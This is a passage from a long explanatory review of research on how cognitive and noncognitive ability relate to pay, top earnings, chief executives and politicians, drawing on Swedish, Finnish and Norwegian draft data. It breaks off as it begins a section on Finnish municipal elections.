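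Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues (2018), in *The rising return to non-cognitive skill*, used the same ratings to study the pay of men aged 38 to 42 in each year from 1992 to 2013. In the private sector, the extra pay associated with one standard deviation more noncognitive ability rose from about 7 to 14 percent. The extra pay associated with cognitive ability changed much less, and it fell somewhat after 2000.

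Edin and colleagues think that changes in employers' needs explain most of the increase. Computers and workers abroad can take over many well-defined mental tasks, but someone who coordinates other people's work is harder to replace. The return to noncognitive ability, relative to cognitive ability, did rise more where companies invested more in information technology or moved more work abroad. About half of the increase occurred because occupations that employ many men with high noncognitive ability came to pay relatively more, or such men increasingly moved into well-paid occupations. The increase was largest among the top tenth of earners, so noncognitive ability now seems to matter at both ends of the pay scale.

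The Swedish results also show how much the ranking depends on whether researchers adjust for education:

| Increase in wages per standard deviation, 1992–2013 | Cognitive ability | Noncognitive ability |
|---|---|---|
| Without adjusting for education | 11.4% | 9.8% |
| Among men with the same level of education | 6.6% | 7.9% |

Cognitive ability correlates with years of schooling at about 0.5 and noncognitive ability at about 0.3, so adjusting for schooling removes more of the benefit of cognitive ability. The published version, *The Rising Return to Noncognitive Skill* (2022), emphasizes that noncognitive ability has the higher return among men with similar education. This comparison is useful to an employer choosing between two graduates, but it understates the total effect of intelligence.

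The interviews had a reliability of only about 0.50, compared with 0.73 for the cognitive test, so uncorrected estimates would understate the importance of noncognitive ability. But men who impress a psychologist in 25 minutes may also impress employers in job interviews, so some of the link with pay could come from good first impressions rather than better work. The data cover only men.

### Whether test scores partly measure personality

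If personality affects test scores, some of the apparent effect of intelligence may be an effect of personality. *What Grades and Achievement Tests Measure* (Borghans, Golsteyn and colleagues, 2016) makes this argument about achievement tests, which measure what people have learned. Conscientious students learn more in school, and they may also try harder on the test. Even IQ scores depend somewhat on effort. The paper cites an experiment in which less conscientious men did better on an IQ test when they had an incentive.

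One of the data sets Borghans and colleagues used follows people born in Britain during one week in 1970. At age 10, the children took a test similar to Raven's matrices. The data also include the children's answers about self-esteem and their sense of control over their lives, and teachers' ratings of disorganized and antisocial behavior, neuroticism and introversion. The matrices test explained only about 1 percent of the variation in wages at age 38, less than the personality measures did. An achievement test explained more than either. Adjusting for achievement removed about 60 percent of the matrices test's predictive power, and adjusting for school grades removed almost all of it.

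However, the 1 percent figure implies a correlation of 0.10, far below the average of about 0.3 that Strenze found for people in their late thirties. A single short test at age 10 is probably a poor measure of adult intelligence. Stankov also disputes that the advantage of achievement tests must come from personality. Many psychologists regard vocabulary and general knowledge as part of intelligence. Abilities that a matrices test doesn't measure well, such as memory, also affect how much people learn.

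This dispute affects much of the American evidence. Murray's comparisons of siblings, for example, used the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which includes vocabulary, reading comprehension and two math tests. Borghans and colleagues consider it an achievement test and argue that researchers should not use it to measure intelligence.

Some members of the 1979 youth survey had IQ scores in their school records as well as AFQT scores, which allows a check. In an earlier paper, Borghans and colleagues found that the IQ and AFQT scores correlated at 0.65. Adding self-esteem and sense of control to IQ raised the explained variation in AFQT scores from 43 to 48 percent. Salkever (2015), in *Interpreting the NLSY79 empirical data on "IQ" and "achievement"*, criticized this result because many of the IQ percentiles were estimates that the researchers had calculated from other people's records,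 and because the students had often taken the IQ test 5 to 15 years before the AFQT.

Salkever used only percentiles that the schools had recorded, and the correlation rose to 0.75. When he also limited the analysis to younger people with more recent IQ tests, which reduced the average gap to 2.8 years, it reached 0.84. Personality then explained only about 1 additional percentage point of the variation in AFQT scores. These two personality measures don't include conscientiousness, so its influence could be larger. But the AFQT seems to measure much the same thing as the group IQ tests that American schools used, many of which also contained vocabulary and arithmetic questions.

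### Intelligence against the Big Five

Borghans and colleagues also wrote that personality generally predicts important life outcomes better than IQ does. Zisman and Ganzach tested this claim with six large data sets, two of which Borghans and colleagues had used. They compared how much of the variation in success intelligence and the Big Five could each explain. For education, the averages were 23 percent for intelligence and 5 percent for personality. The gap was smaller for pay:

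| Data set | Intelligence test | Intelligence alone | Big Five alone | Intelligence, added last | Big Five, added last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US youth survey from 1979 | AFQT | 14.8% | 2.2% | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| US youth survey from 1997 | AFQT | 9.6% | 2.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| US adolescents (Add Health) | Picture vocabulary | 3.1% | 2.5% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| US adults in midlife (MIDUS) | Short telephone test | 9.1% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
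| Wisconsin high school class of 1957 | School IQ test | 5.8% | 7.9% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| German adults (PIAAC) | Literacy and numeracy | 5.7% | 4.2% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Average | | 8.0% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 1.5% |

The last two columns show incremental validity, which is how much intelligence or personality adds to a prediction that already includes the other. The prediction also already includes sex, family background and, in the two data sets with a wide range of ages, age.

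In their reply, *Comment on "The claim that personality is more important than intelligence"*, Golsteyn, Heckman and Humphries (2022) repeated that the AFQT partly measures personality, so it was bound to predict outcomes well. They called their earlier ranking a side result that depends on the measures, the population and the outcome.

Their objection to the AFQT is only partly convincing. Zisman and Ganzach repeated the analysis of the 1979 survey with IQ scores from school records. Intelligence then explained 7.5 percent of the variation in pay, half as much as with the AFQT but more than three times as much as the Big Five. But the choice of test does affect the overall average. In the three data sets that used neither the AFQT nor the German literacy and numeracy tests, the average shares of variation explained correspond to correlations with pay of about 0.24 for intelligence and 0.23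 for the Big Five.

Correcting for unreliable measurement also makes personality a stronger predictor. The correction matters quite a lot for pay, although Zisman and Ganzach write that it makes little difference. After it, the Big Five explain slightly more of the variation in pay than intelligence does among the US adolescents, almost twice as much in the Wisconsin data and about the same in Germany. Intelligence still explains clearly more in the two youth surveys, and somewhat more among adults in midlife.

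In the Wisconsin data, people who described themselves as open to experience earned more, partly because men rated themselves as more open than women did and also earned much more. Once Zisman and Ganzach adjusted for sex and family background, intelligence added more than personality to the prediction of earnings in all six data sets.

The choice of outcomes also matters. Borghans and colleagues also studied health, life satisfaction, voting and arrests. Zisman and Ganzach left out health and life satisfaction because surveys usually measure them, like personality, by asking people to rate themselves, so someone who tends to give cheerful answers would score high on both. This concern is fair, but it applies less to the British data, in which teachers provided some of the ratings of childhood personality. Zisman and Ganzach excluded those data because they lack the Big Five. In them, childhood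 personality predicted the number of arrests at least as well as IQ did.

Choices like these cannot explain the different results for American adults in midlife, because both teams used the same measures for that group. Both found that personality explained about 5 percent of the variation in pay, but Borghans and colleagues found that intelligence explained 1.8 percent, while Zisman and Ganzach found 9.1 percent. Zisman and Ganzach could not find the reason for this discrepancy and received no answer when they asked about it.

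Overall, intelligence probably predicts pay better than personality does, and its advantage is much larger for education. But personality also seems to matter for pay. When trained interviewers in Sweden assessed noncognitive ability, it was nearly as valuable as cognitive ability.

It is less clear how much of the link between personality and pay is causal. In the 1979 survey, people first answered the Big Five questions at about age 53, by which time a successful career may have made them calmer or more confident. *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research* notes that most studies in this field report associations without testing what causes them.

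### Family background among people with the same scores

In Zisman and Ganzach's data from the 1979 survey, each additional standard deviation of parents' income and education was associated with 0.25 standard deviations more pay among people of the same sex with similar personalities. Among people who also had similar AFQT scores, this fell to 0.09. The corresponding figure for intelligence was 0.31.

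Much of the advantage of coming from a successful family is therefore associated with higher test scores, though it is unclear from these figures whether children inherited their ability or gained it from their upbringing. Personality accounts for much less of the advantage. Adjusting for it reduced the estimated effect of family background only from 0.26 to 0.25, because children from richer and poorer families described their personalities similarly.

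In the other American data sets, the effect of family background among otherwise similar people ranged from 0.09 to 0.21, and the effect of intelligence from 0.14 to 0.25. In the German survey, family background had no clear effect, but the survey recorded only the parents' education, not their income. In another German study, *Occupational Success Across the Lifespan*, parents' status did predict their children's income, though almost entirely through the children's education.

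These estimates probably understate how much family matters for people's finances, because they leave out parents' wealth and inheritances.

### What remains unexplained

Together, these predictors leave most of the variation in pay unexplained. In Zisman and Ganzach's six data sets, sex, family background, intelligence and the Big Five (plus age in two of them) explained 8 to 27 percent of it. The highest figure comes from the Wisconsin data, where sex alone accounted for about 18 percent. People alike in all these respects still differed in pay 86 to 96 percent as much as people picked at random.

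Predictions were much better in Sweden. Among men of the same age in the same year, the two draft ratings explained about 28 percent of the variation in wages, and adding education raised this to about 32 percent. The interviews are probably one reason. Another is that Edin and colleagues used wages converted to full-time pay, which removes differences in hours worked. They also studied only men around 40, which leaves out many people who have not yet settled into a career.

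Some of the unexplained variation comes from errors in the data. Borghans and colleagues estimate that these errors account for at most a quarter of the variation in recorded wages. The rest of the unexplained variation must come from traits that the tests miss and from everything else that affects pay, including occupation, how well the employer is doing, health and luck.

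## Whether ability stops mattering among top earners

The link between ability and pay could be different among top earners than it is on average across all earners. The best-paid people might be no more able than the merely well paid, or extra ability might stop raising pay above a certain level of ability. Either could be true without the other, because the first is about how able high earners are and the second is about how much able people earn.

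### The Swedish plateau

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the draft-test scores of about 59,000 Swedish men at age 18 or 19 with their average wages between the ages of 35 and 45. Average ability rose with pay over most of the range, but above roughly €60,000 a year it levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean (an IQ of 115). The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. According to Linköping University, the top 1 percent earned twice as much as the next 2 percent.

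The University of Amsterdam (2023) quotes Bol, one of the researchers, as saying that the top 10 percent did worse on the test than the other 90 percent. This conflicts with the paper's summary, in which high earners score well above average and only the top 1 percent score lower than the group just below.

Keuschnigg and colleagues found a similar but weaker plateau for occupational prestige. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes the results as scattered at the top of the scale, with no clear rise in ability above a prestige score of about 70. Doctors, lawyers, judges and professors are all in that range, and the differences in prestige between them were unrelated to ability.

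Keuschnigg and colleagues concluded that extreme success is "more likely driven by family resources or luck than by ability", as Low (2023) reports in *You’re right*. But their study didn't measure motivation or social skills. Edin and colleagues found that the return to noncognitive ability in Sweden rose most among the top tenth of earners, so these traits could partly explain why the best-paid men earn more than the rest. Keuschnigg and colleagues also acknowledge that very able people may prefer interesting work to the highest salary, and mention that academia is not the best-paid field.

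### How luck can flatten the curve

The idea that luck could produce a plateau comes partly from simulations by Denrell and Liu (2012), as described by Oikofuge. Each simulated person has a level of skill, usually close to the average, and goes through a series of trials. If an early success makes the next one much more likely, the people with the most successes are less skilled, on average, than people with somewhat fewer. Luck can't help highly skilled people much, because they would have succeeded anyway. They are also rare, so the luckiest of the many moderately skilled people outnumber them at the top.

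If ability and luck both follow a bell curve and add up to determine income, average ability keeps rising with income, however much luck matters. Average ability levels off only if luck influences extreme incomes more than ordinary ones.

Even a real plateau in IQ among top earners would not show that ability had stopped raising income, because a plateau can also appear when some careers are riskier than others. Suppose that a person's income score is the sum of ability and luck, and that each standard deviation of ability adds one point for everyone. Nine in ten people have steady jobs, in which luck has a standard deviation of one point. The others have risky jobs, in which it has a standard deviation of three points. The average IQ is then 114 among people two points above the mean score, 118 at three points and 111 at five points. Almost nine in ten of the people at five points have risky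 jobs, and most of them got there through luck, but ability still adds as much to their incomes as to anyone else's.

### Finland and Norway

Terviö repeated the Swedish analysis with Finnish conscripts, using pay at the same ages and ability scores on the same nine-point scale. The two countries' curves look almost identical below the top tenth of earners. Within the top tenth, average ability stayed flat in Sweden but kept rising in Finland, more steeply toward the top. In the top percentile of Finnish earners, 29 percent had the highest ability score. In Sweden, the share with the highest score was flat from the 90th to the 97th percentile of earnings and fell steeply above that.

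The steep rise in Finland doesn't necessarily mean that ability matters more at the top. Percentiles divide people into equal groups, but the income gaps between these groups are much larger at the top than in the middle. A straight-line relation between income and ability therefore looks steeper at the top when one plots it against percentiles. With a correlation of 0.43, and if both measures follow the bell curve, the expected results are close to what Terviö found:

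| Earnings percentile | Average ability percentile, expected | Average ability percentile, Finland |
|---|---|---|
| 80th | about 60th | 60th |
| 90th | about 66th | 68th |
| Top | about 80th | 80th |

Under the same assumptions, average ability in Sweden should have risen by about nine IQ points between the 90th percentile of earners and the top 1 percent, but it stayed flat.

In the Finnish data, ability varied less among top earners, whereas the simple rule implies that it varies equally at every level of income. The middle half of scores spanned about 1.5 standard deviations in the lower half of the earnings distribution and 0.9 at the top. Scores at different income levels still overlapped a lot. About a quarter of the men at the 80th percentile of earnings scored higher than the average man at the 98th.

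The Finnish army also asks conscripts 218 yes-or-no questions about traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation. Average scores on this noncognitive test rose toward the top in much the same way, although the two tests correlate at only 0.41.

Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö later extended the comparison to Norway, with more than 350,000 men from each country. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reprints their summary. The results for Norway closely resembled those for Finland. In both countries, men in the top percentile of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners, who scored about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom percentile. Some men with high scores earned very little, but hardly any of the top earners had very low scores.

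Marginal Revolution connects this result to a claim in the book *Talent* that the top performers in virtually any field are extremely smart. The Nordic figures don't support such a strong claim about top earners, because one standard deviation above the middle is bright but not exceptional. The best-paid men seem to be about equally able in all three countries. The countries' results differ mainly on whether these men are more able than men who are merely well paid.

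### Why Sweden might be different

Terviö could not explain the difference but suggested several possible causes. One is how each country records the income of business owners. The Swedish study used wages, and an owner can often take a low wage and receive dividends instead, or let the company grow in value. If many able owners did this, they would be missing from the top of the wage distribution. But Finnish tax law also encourages owners to do this, and leaving business income out of the Finnish data had little effect on the results.

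The men may also have taken the tests with different levels of motivation. Swedes took theirs before military service, so the results include men who never served, while Finnish conscripts took theirs in the first weeks of service. If future top earners in Sweden made less effort, their scores would understate their ability. But the shortfall in effort would have to be much larger among them than among other men, because the curves match so well below the top tenth. Men missing from the data can't easily explain the Finnish result either, because more than 85 percent of the top tenth of Finnish earners had taken the test.

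The cap on high wages in the Finnish data is also an unlikely explanation. It affects almost 90 percent of the annual wage records of men in the top percentile. Because it hides differences among the best-paid men, it should generally flatten the Finnish curve. It might also have some opposite effect, since it keeps one enormous bonus from raising a man's 11-year average. Because of the cap, the Finnish data can't show whether ability levels off within the top 1 percent, for example among the top 0.1 percent.

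The coarse nine-point scale doesn't seem to cause the plateau either. Terviö got nearly the same curve with a much finer scale. Norway also scores its test on a nine-point scale, according to *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts*, but its data show no plateau.

The samples differ more. Wash Park Prophet (2023), a blog, quotes the paper's description of its sampling. The researchers started with 670,203 men who entered the Swedish labor market between 1991 and 2003, and kept only the 59,387 who had taken the draft test in certain years and whose careers they could follow for 11 years around the age of 40. A man tested in 1980 was about 30 in 1991, so if he had gone straight from school to work, he would have started too early to be included. The sample may therefore contain an unusually large share of men who studied for a long time.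 Terviö's analysis covers men born between 1962 and 1974, regardless of when they started work, and 336,000 of them had complete records. But it is unclear why a difference in samples would affect only the top of the curve.

The top 1 percent of earners in the Swedish sample are about 590 men, so their average IQ has a margin of error of a little over one point. Chance could therefore explain a very small drop at the top, but not the absence of a nine-point rise.

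The blogger persistentruminator suggested in *IQ & Income* that the Swedish men were at an earlier stage of their careers. The blogger looked at the paper's charts for men 2, 10 and 20 years into their careers, where the top earners' curve was almost flat at 10 years but still seemed to rise slowly at 20. This could mean that high ability takes a long time to pay off fully. Career stage doesn't explain the main difference between the countries, however, because the main Swedish and Finnish results both use pay between ages 35 and 45.

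Ability could also be a weaker guide to who becomes a top earner if some industries pay much more than others for equally able people. Böhm's *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* used Swedish test scores to study why pay in finance had risen so much. It found that finance workers had not become more talented, either on average or at the top, and that changes in the value of talent could not account for the increase. Finance also pays well in other countries, so the pattern may not be specific to Sweden.

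None of these explanations is convincing by itself. The Swedish result is weak evidence that ability generally stops rising with pay among top earners, because Finland and Norway show no plateau.

### How much the most able people earn

To find out whether people of high ability earn more, researchers need to group people by ability and compare their earnings. Very able people can have very high incomes and still be a small minority of top earners, because there are so few of them. Even if everyone in the top 1 in 10,000 for ability reached the top 1 percent of earners, they would make up only 1 percent of those earners.

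In Finland, Terviö found that average earnings rose with ability across the whole range. The relation was nearly linear between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability and slightly steeper above that. It was steeper still at the top when Terviö measured earnings in euros instead of ranks, because the highest incomes are so far above the rest. Men in the top percentile of ability were among the top 1 percent of all Finnish wage earners in 11 percent of the years studied.

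High ability also seems to raise earnings in Sweden. *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* cites an analysis of Swedish military draft data by Lindqvist and colleagues, in which earnings rose most steeply with ability among men with the lowest scores, and at a similar, slower rate in all the other groups, including the highest. The Swedish plateau therefore probably reflects who reaches the best-paid jobs rather than a limit on how much ability can help.

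Some researchers have looked for such a limit in large surveys. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, analyzed four long-running studies with a total of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. They tested the popular idea that intelligence stops helping, or even becomes harmful, above an IQ of 100 or 120. Ability in youth went with better results for most of the occupational, educational, health and social outcomes they studied. Allowing the relation to curve improved the predictions by only about 0.1 percentage points of explained variation on average, and the few larger effects did not appear consistently. They found no threshold and no disadvantage to high ability. (Some studies of leaders do report a disadvantage, which may depend on how followers respond to them.)

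This is good evidence against a low threshold, but weaker evidence against a high one. Suppose that each standard deviation of ability improves an outcome by 0.3 standard deviations up to some threshold and has no effect beyond it. A model that included the threshold would explain about 0.8 percentage points more of the variation than one that left it out if the threshold were at an IQ of 100, and 0.2 points more if it were at 120. At 130 the difference would be only 0.05 points, because so few people score higher. Ability could therefore stop mattering above 130 with hardly any effect on explained variation. Surveys also tend to miss people with very high incomes, as Keuschnigg points out.

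Ability has a curved relationship with some financial outcomes. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* found that people with average childhood ability later had more debt than those with low or high ability. Savings rose at an increasing rate with ability, but this effect was no longer significant after adjusting for income. The relationship between ability and wealth was nearly linear for most people, with departures mainly at the extremes.

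### Differences within the top 1 percent

To study IQ thresholds above 130, researchers need a large group of exceptionally able people and a test hard enough to tell them apart. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project, has both. It gave the SAT, which is designed for 17- and 18-year-olds, to children by the age of 13. A math score of 500 put a child in the top 1 in 200 for that age, and 700 in the top 1 in 10,000. Most of these children would have scored near the maximum if they had taken the test at the usual age.

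Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, divided more than 2,300 people in the top 1 percent for ability into four equal groups by their scores at 13. More than 25 years later, people in the highest group were much more likely than those in the lowest to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific or literary publication, or an income in the top 5 percent of the US population. The results were similar when the researchers accounted for how much education people had and the quality of their universities.

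The project also followed 320 people in the top 1 in 10,000 for math or verbal ability. Of these, 44 percent earned a doctorate, compared with under 2 percent of the general population, and 15 percent had a patent, compared with about 1 percent. In a similar group of 259 people from a talent search at Duke University, 37 percent earned a doctorate and 9 percent had a patent. Both groups were more accomplished than typical members of the top 1 percent in ability.

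Lubinski and Benbow think earlier researchers saw a threshold because their tests were too easy, their samples too small or their measures of success too ordinary. If half of a group gets a good degree, for example, the degree can't show which graduates will later make an important discovery. Some earlier studies also ended before their participants had time to become experts.

These results are strong evidence that differences in ability still predict success at very high levels, but part of the effect may come from opportunity. Lubinski and Benbow report that special educational programs increase the chance of an exceptional career, and the highest scorers may have better access to them. Children in talent searches may also be unusually motivated or have ambitious parents. However, *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports that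 similar patterns have been found within the top 1 percent in random samples.

The evidence is also better for academic and creative success than for pay. An income in the top 5 percent is still far below the incomes of the very richest people. Many participants also chose careers that rarely lead to great wealth. For example, about 11 percent of the 320 people in the top 1 in 10,000 in ability had tenure at a college or university. Such choices could help explain why exceptionally able people are not more common among top earners.

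*Systematic Literature Review*, which covers the careers of gifted adults, reports that they earn more than comparison groups, including college graduates. Another review, *Giftedness identification and cognitive, physiological and psychological characteristics of gifted children*, reports a noticeable later income advantage only for boys. The Nordic draft data cover only men, so they can't show whether the relation between ability and high pay is different for women.

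### Creativity and invention

Some psychologists have proposed that intelligence helps creativity up to a threshold, above which other qualities matter more. Wai and Brown (2021) reviewed the evidence in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* and found little support for this. Several of the studies that reported a threshold were small, and the thresholds they reported differed. Larger studies generally found none. Even J. P. Guilford, who popularized the idea, could not confirm it.

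A related idea is that creative achievement requires a certain level of intelligence but isn't guaranteed by it. Wai and Brown cite research in which people with below-average reasoning ability in childhood rarely had major creative achievements later, and many with high ability had none. Higher ability could still steadily improve a person's chances, even if most people who have it never create anything important.

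Finnish data on inventors fit this pattern. Terviö cites a study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues that linked patent filings to the army's test scores. The share of men who became inventors rose with cognitive ability up to the highest scores. About 7 percent of men with the highest score on the visual puzzles were inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of those who scored below the median.

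## How able chief executives and politicians are

Chief executives and politicians have power over other people, while many top earners have little. The Swedish draft tests measured the ability of both chief executives and politicians at about 18, long before they reached the top.

### Chief executives in Sweden

In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) studied 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010, not counting banks, insurers and the smallest firms. Draft records gave the men's cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height. The table shows the share of all men who were below the median chief executive on each measure.

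| Measure | Small companies (assets under about $13 million) | Large companies (assets over about $1.3 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 66% | 83% |
| Noncognitive ability | 73% | 92% |
| Height | 57% | 74% |
| All three combined | 77% | 95% |
| Labor income | 87% | 99.9% |

The median chief executive of a large company had an IQ of about 114. Fewer than one in five of these chief executives were in the top 5 percent for cognitive ability, and one in twenty scored below the 46th percentile. In *The Bell Curve*, Herrnstein and Murray had estimated that 70 to 80 percent of American executives and managers had IQs of about 120 or more, although most of those people had much less important jobs than running a large company.

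The combined measure weights each trait by how well it predicts becoming a chief executive. Noncognitive ability gets 58 percent of the weight, cognitive ability 31 percent and height 12 percent. By these weights, an extra centimeter of height improves a man's chances about as much as an extra 0.9 IQ points.

About 18,000 men in corporate management had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief, or more than 100 for each of the 148 large-company chiefs. Of these men, 3,610 ran smaller companies. The figure covers managers in all companies and is based on the three traits together, but Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren’t necessarily the smartest in the company* presents it as more than a hundred smarter people working under each top executive.

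Almost everyone with outstanding traits fails to reach the top because there are so few top jobs, but the traits still greatly improve a man's chances. Half of the large-company chiefs scored in the top 5 percent of men on the combined measure, so men in this group were about 20 times as likely as other men to get such a job.

Some able people may not become chief executives because they don't want the pressure of running a large company. Adams and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason, because so many of the men with better traits had already chosen careers in management. They suggest that work experience, early contacts and luck also matter, but did not measure any of these.

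Ownership also affects who gets the job. Founders and heirs who ran family companies scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in cognitive ability than the chief executives of other companies, and most of this gap remained after adjusting for company size. Heirs compete only with relatives, and founders don't need a board's approval to start a company.

### What ability adds to their pay

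The large-company chiefs earned about 12 times as much as the average man outside a few highly paid professions. Their cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height explain only about a tenth of this gap on a logarithmic scale. Among otherwise similar men, pay was about 10 percent higher for each standard deviation of cognitive ability and about 12 percent higher for each standard deviation of noncognitive ability. The average large-company chief was one standard deviation above the mean in cognitive ability, 1.3 above it in noncognitive ability and about 4 centimeters taller than average. Together, these advantages predict pay only about 29 percent above average.

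Adams and colleagues conclude that scarcity of these traits does not explain why companies pay chief executives so much. But their calculation assumes that ability raises pay by the same percentage in every job. Some economists, including Terviö, argue that ability is worth more at the head of a large company. If a slightly better chief executive raises a company's value by 0.1 percent, the gain is $10,000 at a company worth $10 million and $10 million at one worth $10 billion. Large companies could therefore pay far more for someone only slightly better.

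The Swedish data partly support this argument. More able men tended to run larger companies, and larger companies paid more. Among chief executives, each standard deviation of cognitive ability was associated with about 13 percent more pay, and each standard deviation of noncognitive ability with about 11 percent more. Adjusting for company size reduced both figures by about half, so ability seems to raise pay in large part by helping men get jobs running larger companies.

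Pay kept rising with cognitive ability up to the highest scores, even when Adams and colleagues divided the men in the top 4 percent for ability into four smaller groups. The relation between ability and the logarithm of pay was close to a straight line except among the lowest scorers.

But most differences in pay between chief executives had little to do with these traits. Adding all three traits to a model that included only the year and the men's age group raised the share of pay variation it explained by about 7 percentage points. Adding company size instead raised it by 37 points.

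The traits were even less useful for predicting how a man ran his company. Among almost 1,700 chiefs who had led at least two companies, the traits explained at most about 3 percent of the differences in investment, borrowing, dividends and similar decisions. Men with higher cognitive ability borrowed more and bought slightly more companies. Their companies were slightly less profitable, perhaps because struggling companies look for abler chiefs.

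### What a modest correlation predicts

The median large-company chief executive was at the 99.9th percentile of income but only the 83rd percentile of cognitive ability. A modest link between ability and income that stays the same at every level would produce about the same result, so this gap does not show that ability stops mattering near the top.

On a bell curve, the 99.9th percentile is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. If ability and income correlate at 0.31, people at the 99.9th percentile of income should average 0.31 × 3.09, or 0.96, standard deviations above the mean in ability, which is the 83rd percentile. Adams and colleagues do not make this calculation.

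The correlation of 0.31 is an assumption, because the study doesn't report one. It is the average that Strenze found for people in their late thirties, but the result depends quite a lot on the value used:

| Assumed correlation between ability and income | Expected ability percentile at the 99.9th percentile of income |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 73rd |
| 0.25 | 78th |
| 0.31 | 83rd |
| 0.43 | 91st |

The highest correlation between cognitive ability and income fits Terviö's 11-year averages of Finnish earnings. If the Swedish correlation were that high, chief executives would be less able than the calculation predicts. The Swedish correlation, which is for income in a single year, is probably lower. A model with all three traits, several occupations and the year explained only 8 percent of the variation in the logarithm of annual income, which implies a correlation with cognitive ability of at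 most 0.28. Years in which people worked very little probably reduce this figure, so 0.31 is a reasonable middle value.

The calculation also assumes bell curves, a straight-line relation and the same spread of ability at every level of income. The last assumption doesn't hold for chief executives. It implies that one in twenty chief executives of large companies would score below the 27th percentile of ability, but the actual cutoff was the 46th percentile. Terviö found that the spread of ability also narrows among top earners in Finland. It may be very hard to run a large company without at least average ability, even though high ability is far from enough.

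Finally, the calculation assumes that chief executives are typical of people with such high incomes, which seems doubtful for noncognitive ability. The same calculation would predict their 92nd percentile in noncognitive ability only if that ability correlated with income at 0.46. In these data, it was only slightly more strongly related to pay than cognitive ability was. Boards may favor confident, persistent people, or such people may be more likely to want the job.

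The modest scores of Swedish executives are therefore consistent with intelligence remaining useful at every level, but they don't rule out a point above which more of it stops helping. The sample contains only 148 chiefs of large companies, and the nine-point scale is too coarse to separate the ablest men. The percentiles for the median chief are estimates based on that scale.

### Politicians in Sweden

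Economists have had reasons to expect politicians to be less able than average. Able people can usually earn more elsewhere, so they give up more by entering politics. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, tested this idea with Swedish records of candidates and elected politicians. The test scores cover only men born between 1951 and 1980. These are the averages for 2011, on scales from 1 to 9:

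| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Annual earnings (thousands of kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council candidates who were not elected | 5.5 | 5.5 | 286 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 | 379 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
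| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 | 513 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |

Politicians scored above average on cognitive tests, and those in more important offices scored higher. Over the six elections from 1991 to 2010, mayors averaged 0.68 standard deviations above the population mean and members of parliament averaged 0.84, equivalent to IQs of about 110 and 113. Politicians also earned more than other people before they took office. Both findings contradict the theory that politics attracts people who could not find good jobs.

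The most powerful and best-paid groups in the table were not the most intelligent. Doctors had the highest cognitive scores but earned a third as much as the chief executives of large companies. Economists had the second-highest cognitive scores but scored about the same on leadership as municipal councillors.

The leadership scores come from interviews with psychologists and should be interpreted with some caution. Only men with a cognitive score of at least 5 received one, so the scores cover only men of roughly average or higher ability. The psychologists also saw each man's cognitive results before the interview, which may have influenced their ratings.

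A modest correlation between ability and political power could also explain the scores of members of parliament. Sweden has 349 of them among about 7 million adults. If they were the 349 most politically powerful adults, their power would average about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean, and a correlation of 0.2 would be enough to produce their average score. The comparison is rough, because most people never seek office and some mayors have more power than an ordinary member of parliament.

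### Whether politicians owe their position to their families

Dal Bó and colleagues tested whether politicians score well only because they come from privileged families, which could give them a good education and useful contacts. They compared politicians with their siblings (only brothers, for the draft tests). Elected politicians had clearly higher cognitive scores than their brothers, and this gap was 70 percent as large as the gap between politicians and the general population.

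Politicians' brothers scored closer to the population average than to the politicians, which is strong evidence that individual ability matters. Brothers' scores correlate at about 0.5, so if only individual ability affected who entered politics, the brothers should score about halfway between the politicians and the population average. If privileged families were the main reason for politicians' high scores, the brothers should score closer to the politicians than that.

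The politicians' fathers also had fairly ordinary incomes. In 1979, the fathers of future councillors and mayors ranked, on average, at almost the same income percentile as other men's fathers. The fathers of future members of parliament were somewhat richer, at the 60th percentile compared with the 52nd for the population. Doctors and chief executives of large companies were much more likely to have fathers with high incomes.

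Politicians from poorer families were also well above average in ability. Among men whose fathers were in the bottom quarter for income, councillors scored half a standard deviation higher than other men in the same group. Among men whose fathers were in the top quarter, the difference was 0.39 standard deviations.

Swedish parties seem to contribute to this pattern. They rank their candidates on the ballot, and those near the top tend to have higher scores. Pay also attracts able people, since politicians were more able in municipalities that paid their mayors better. But even parties with almost no chance of winning a full-time position had candidates who were clearly more able than the local population, so an interest in politics itself probably matters as well.

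### Newer evidence from Finland

Finnish voters choose an individual candidate rather than a ranked list, so parties have less control over who wins. This makes Finland a useful test of whether ordinary voters also select able politicians. *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection* (Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues, 2025) linked the Finnish army's tests to six municipal elections between 1996 and 2017.

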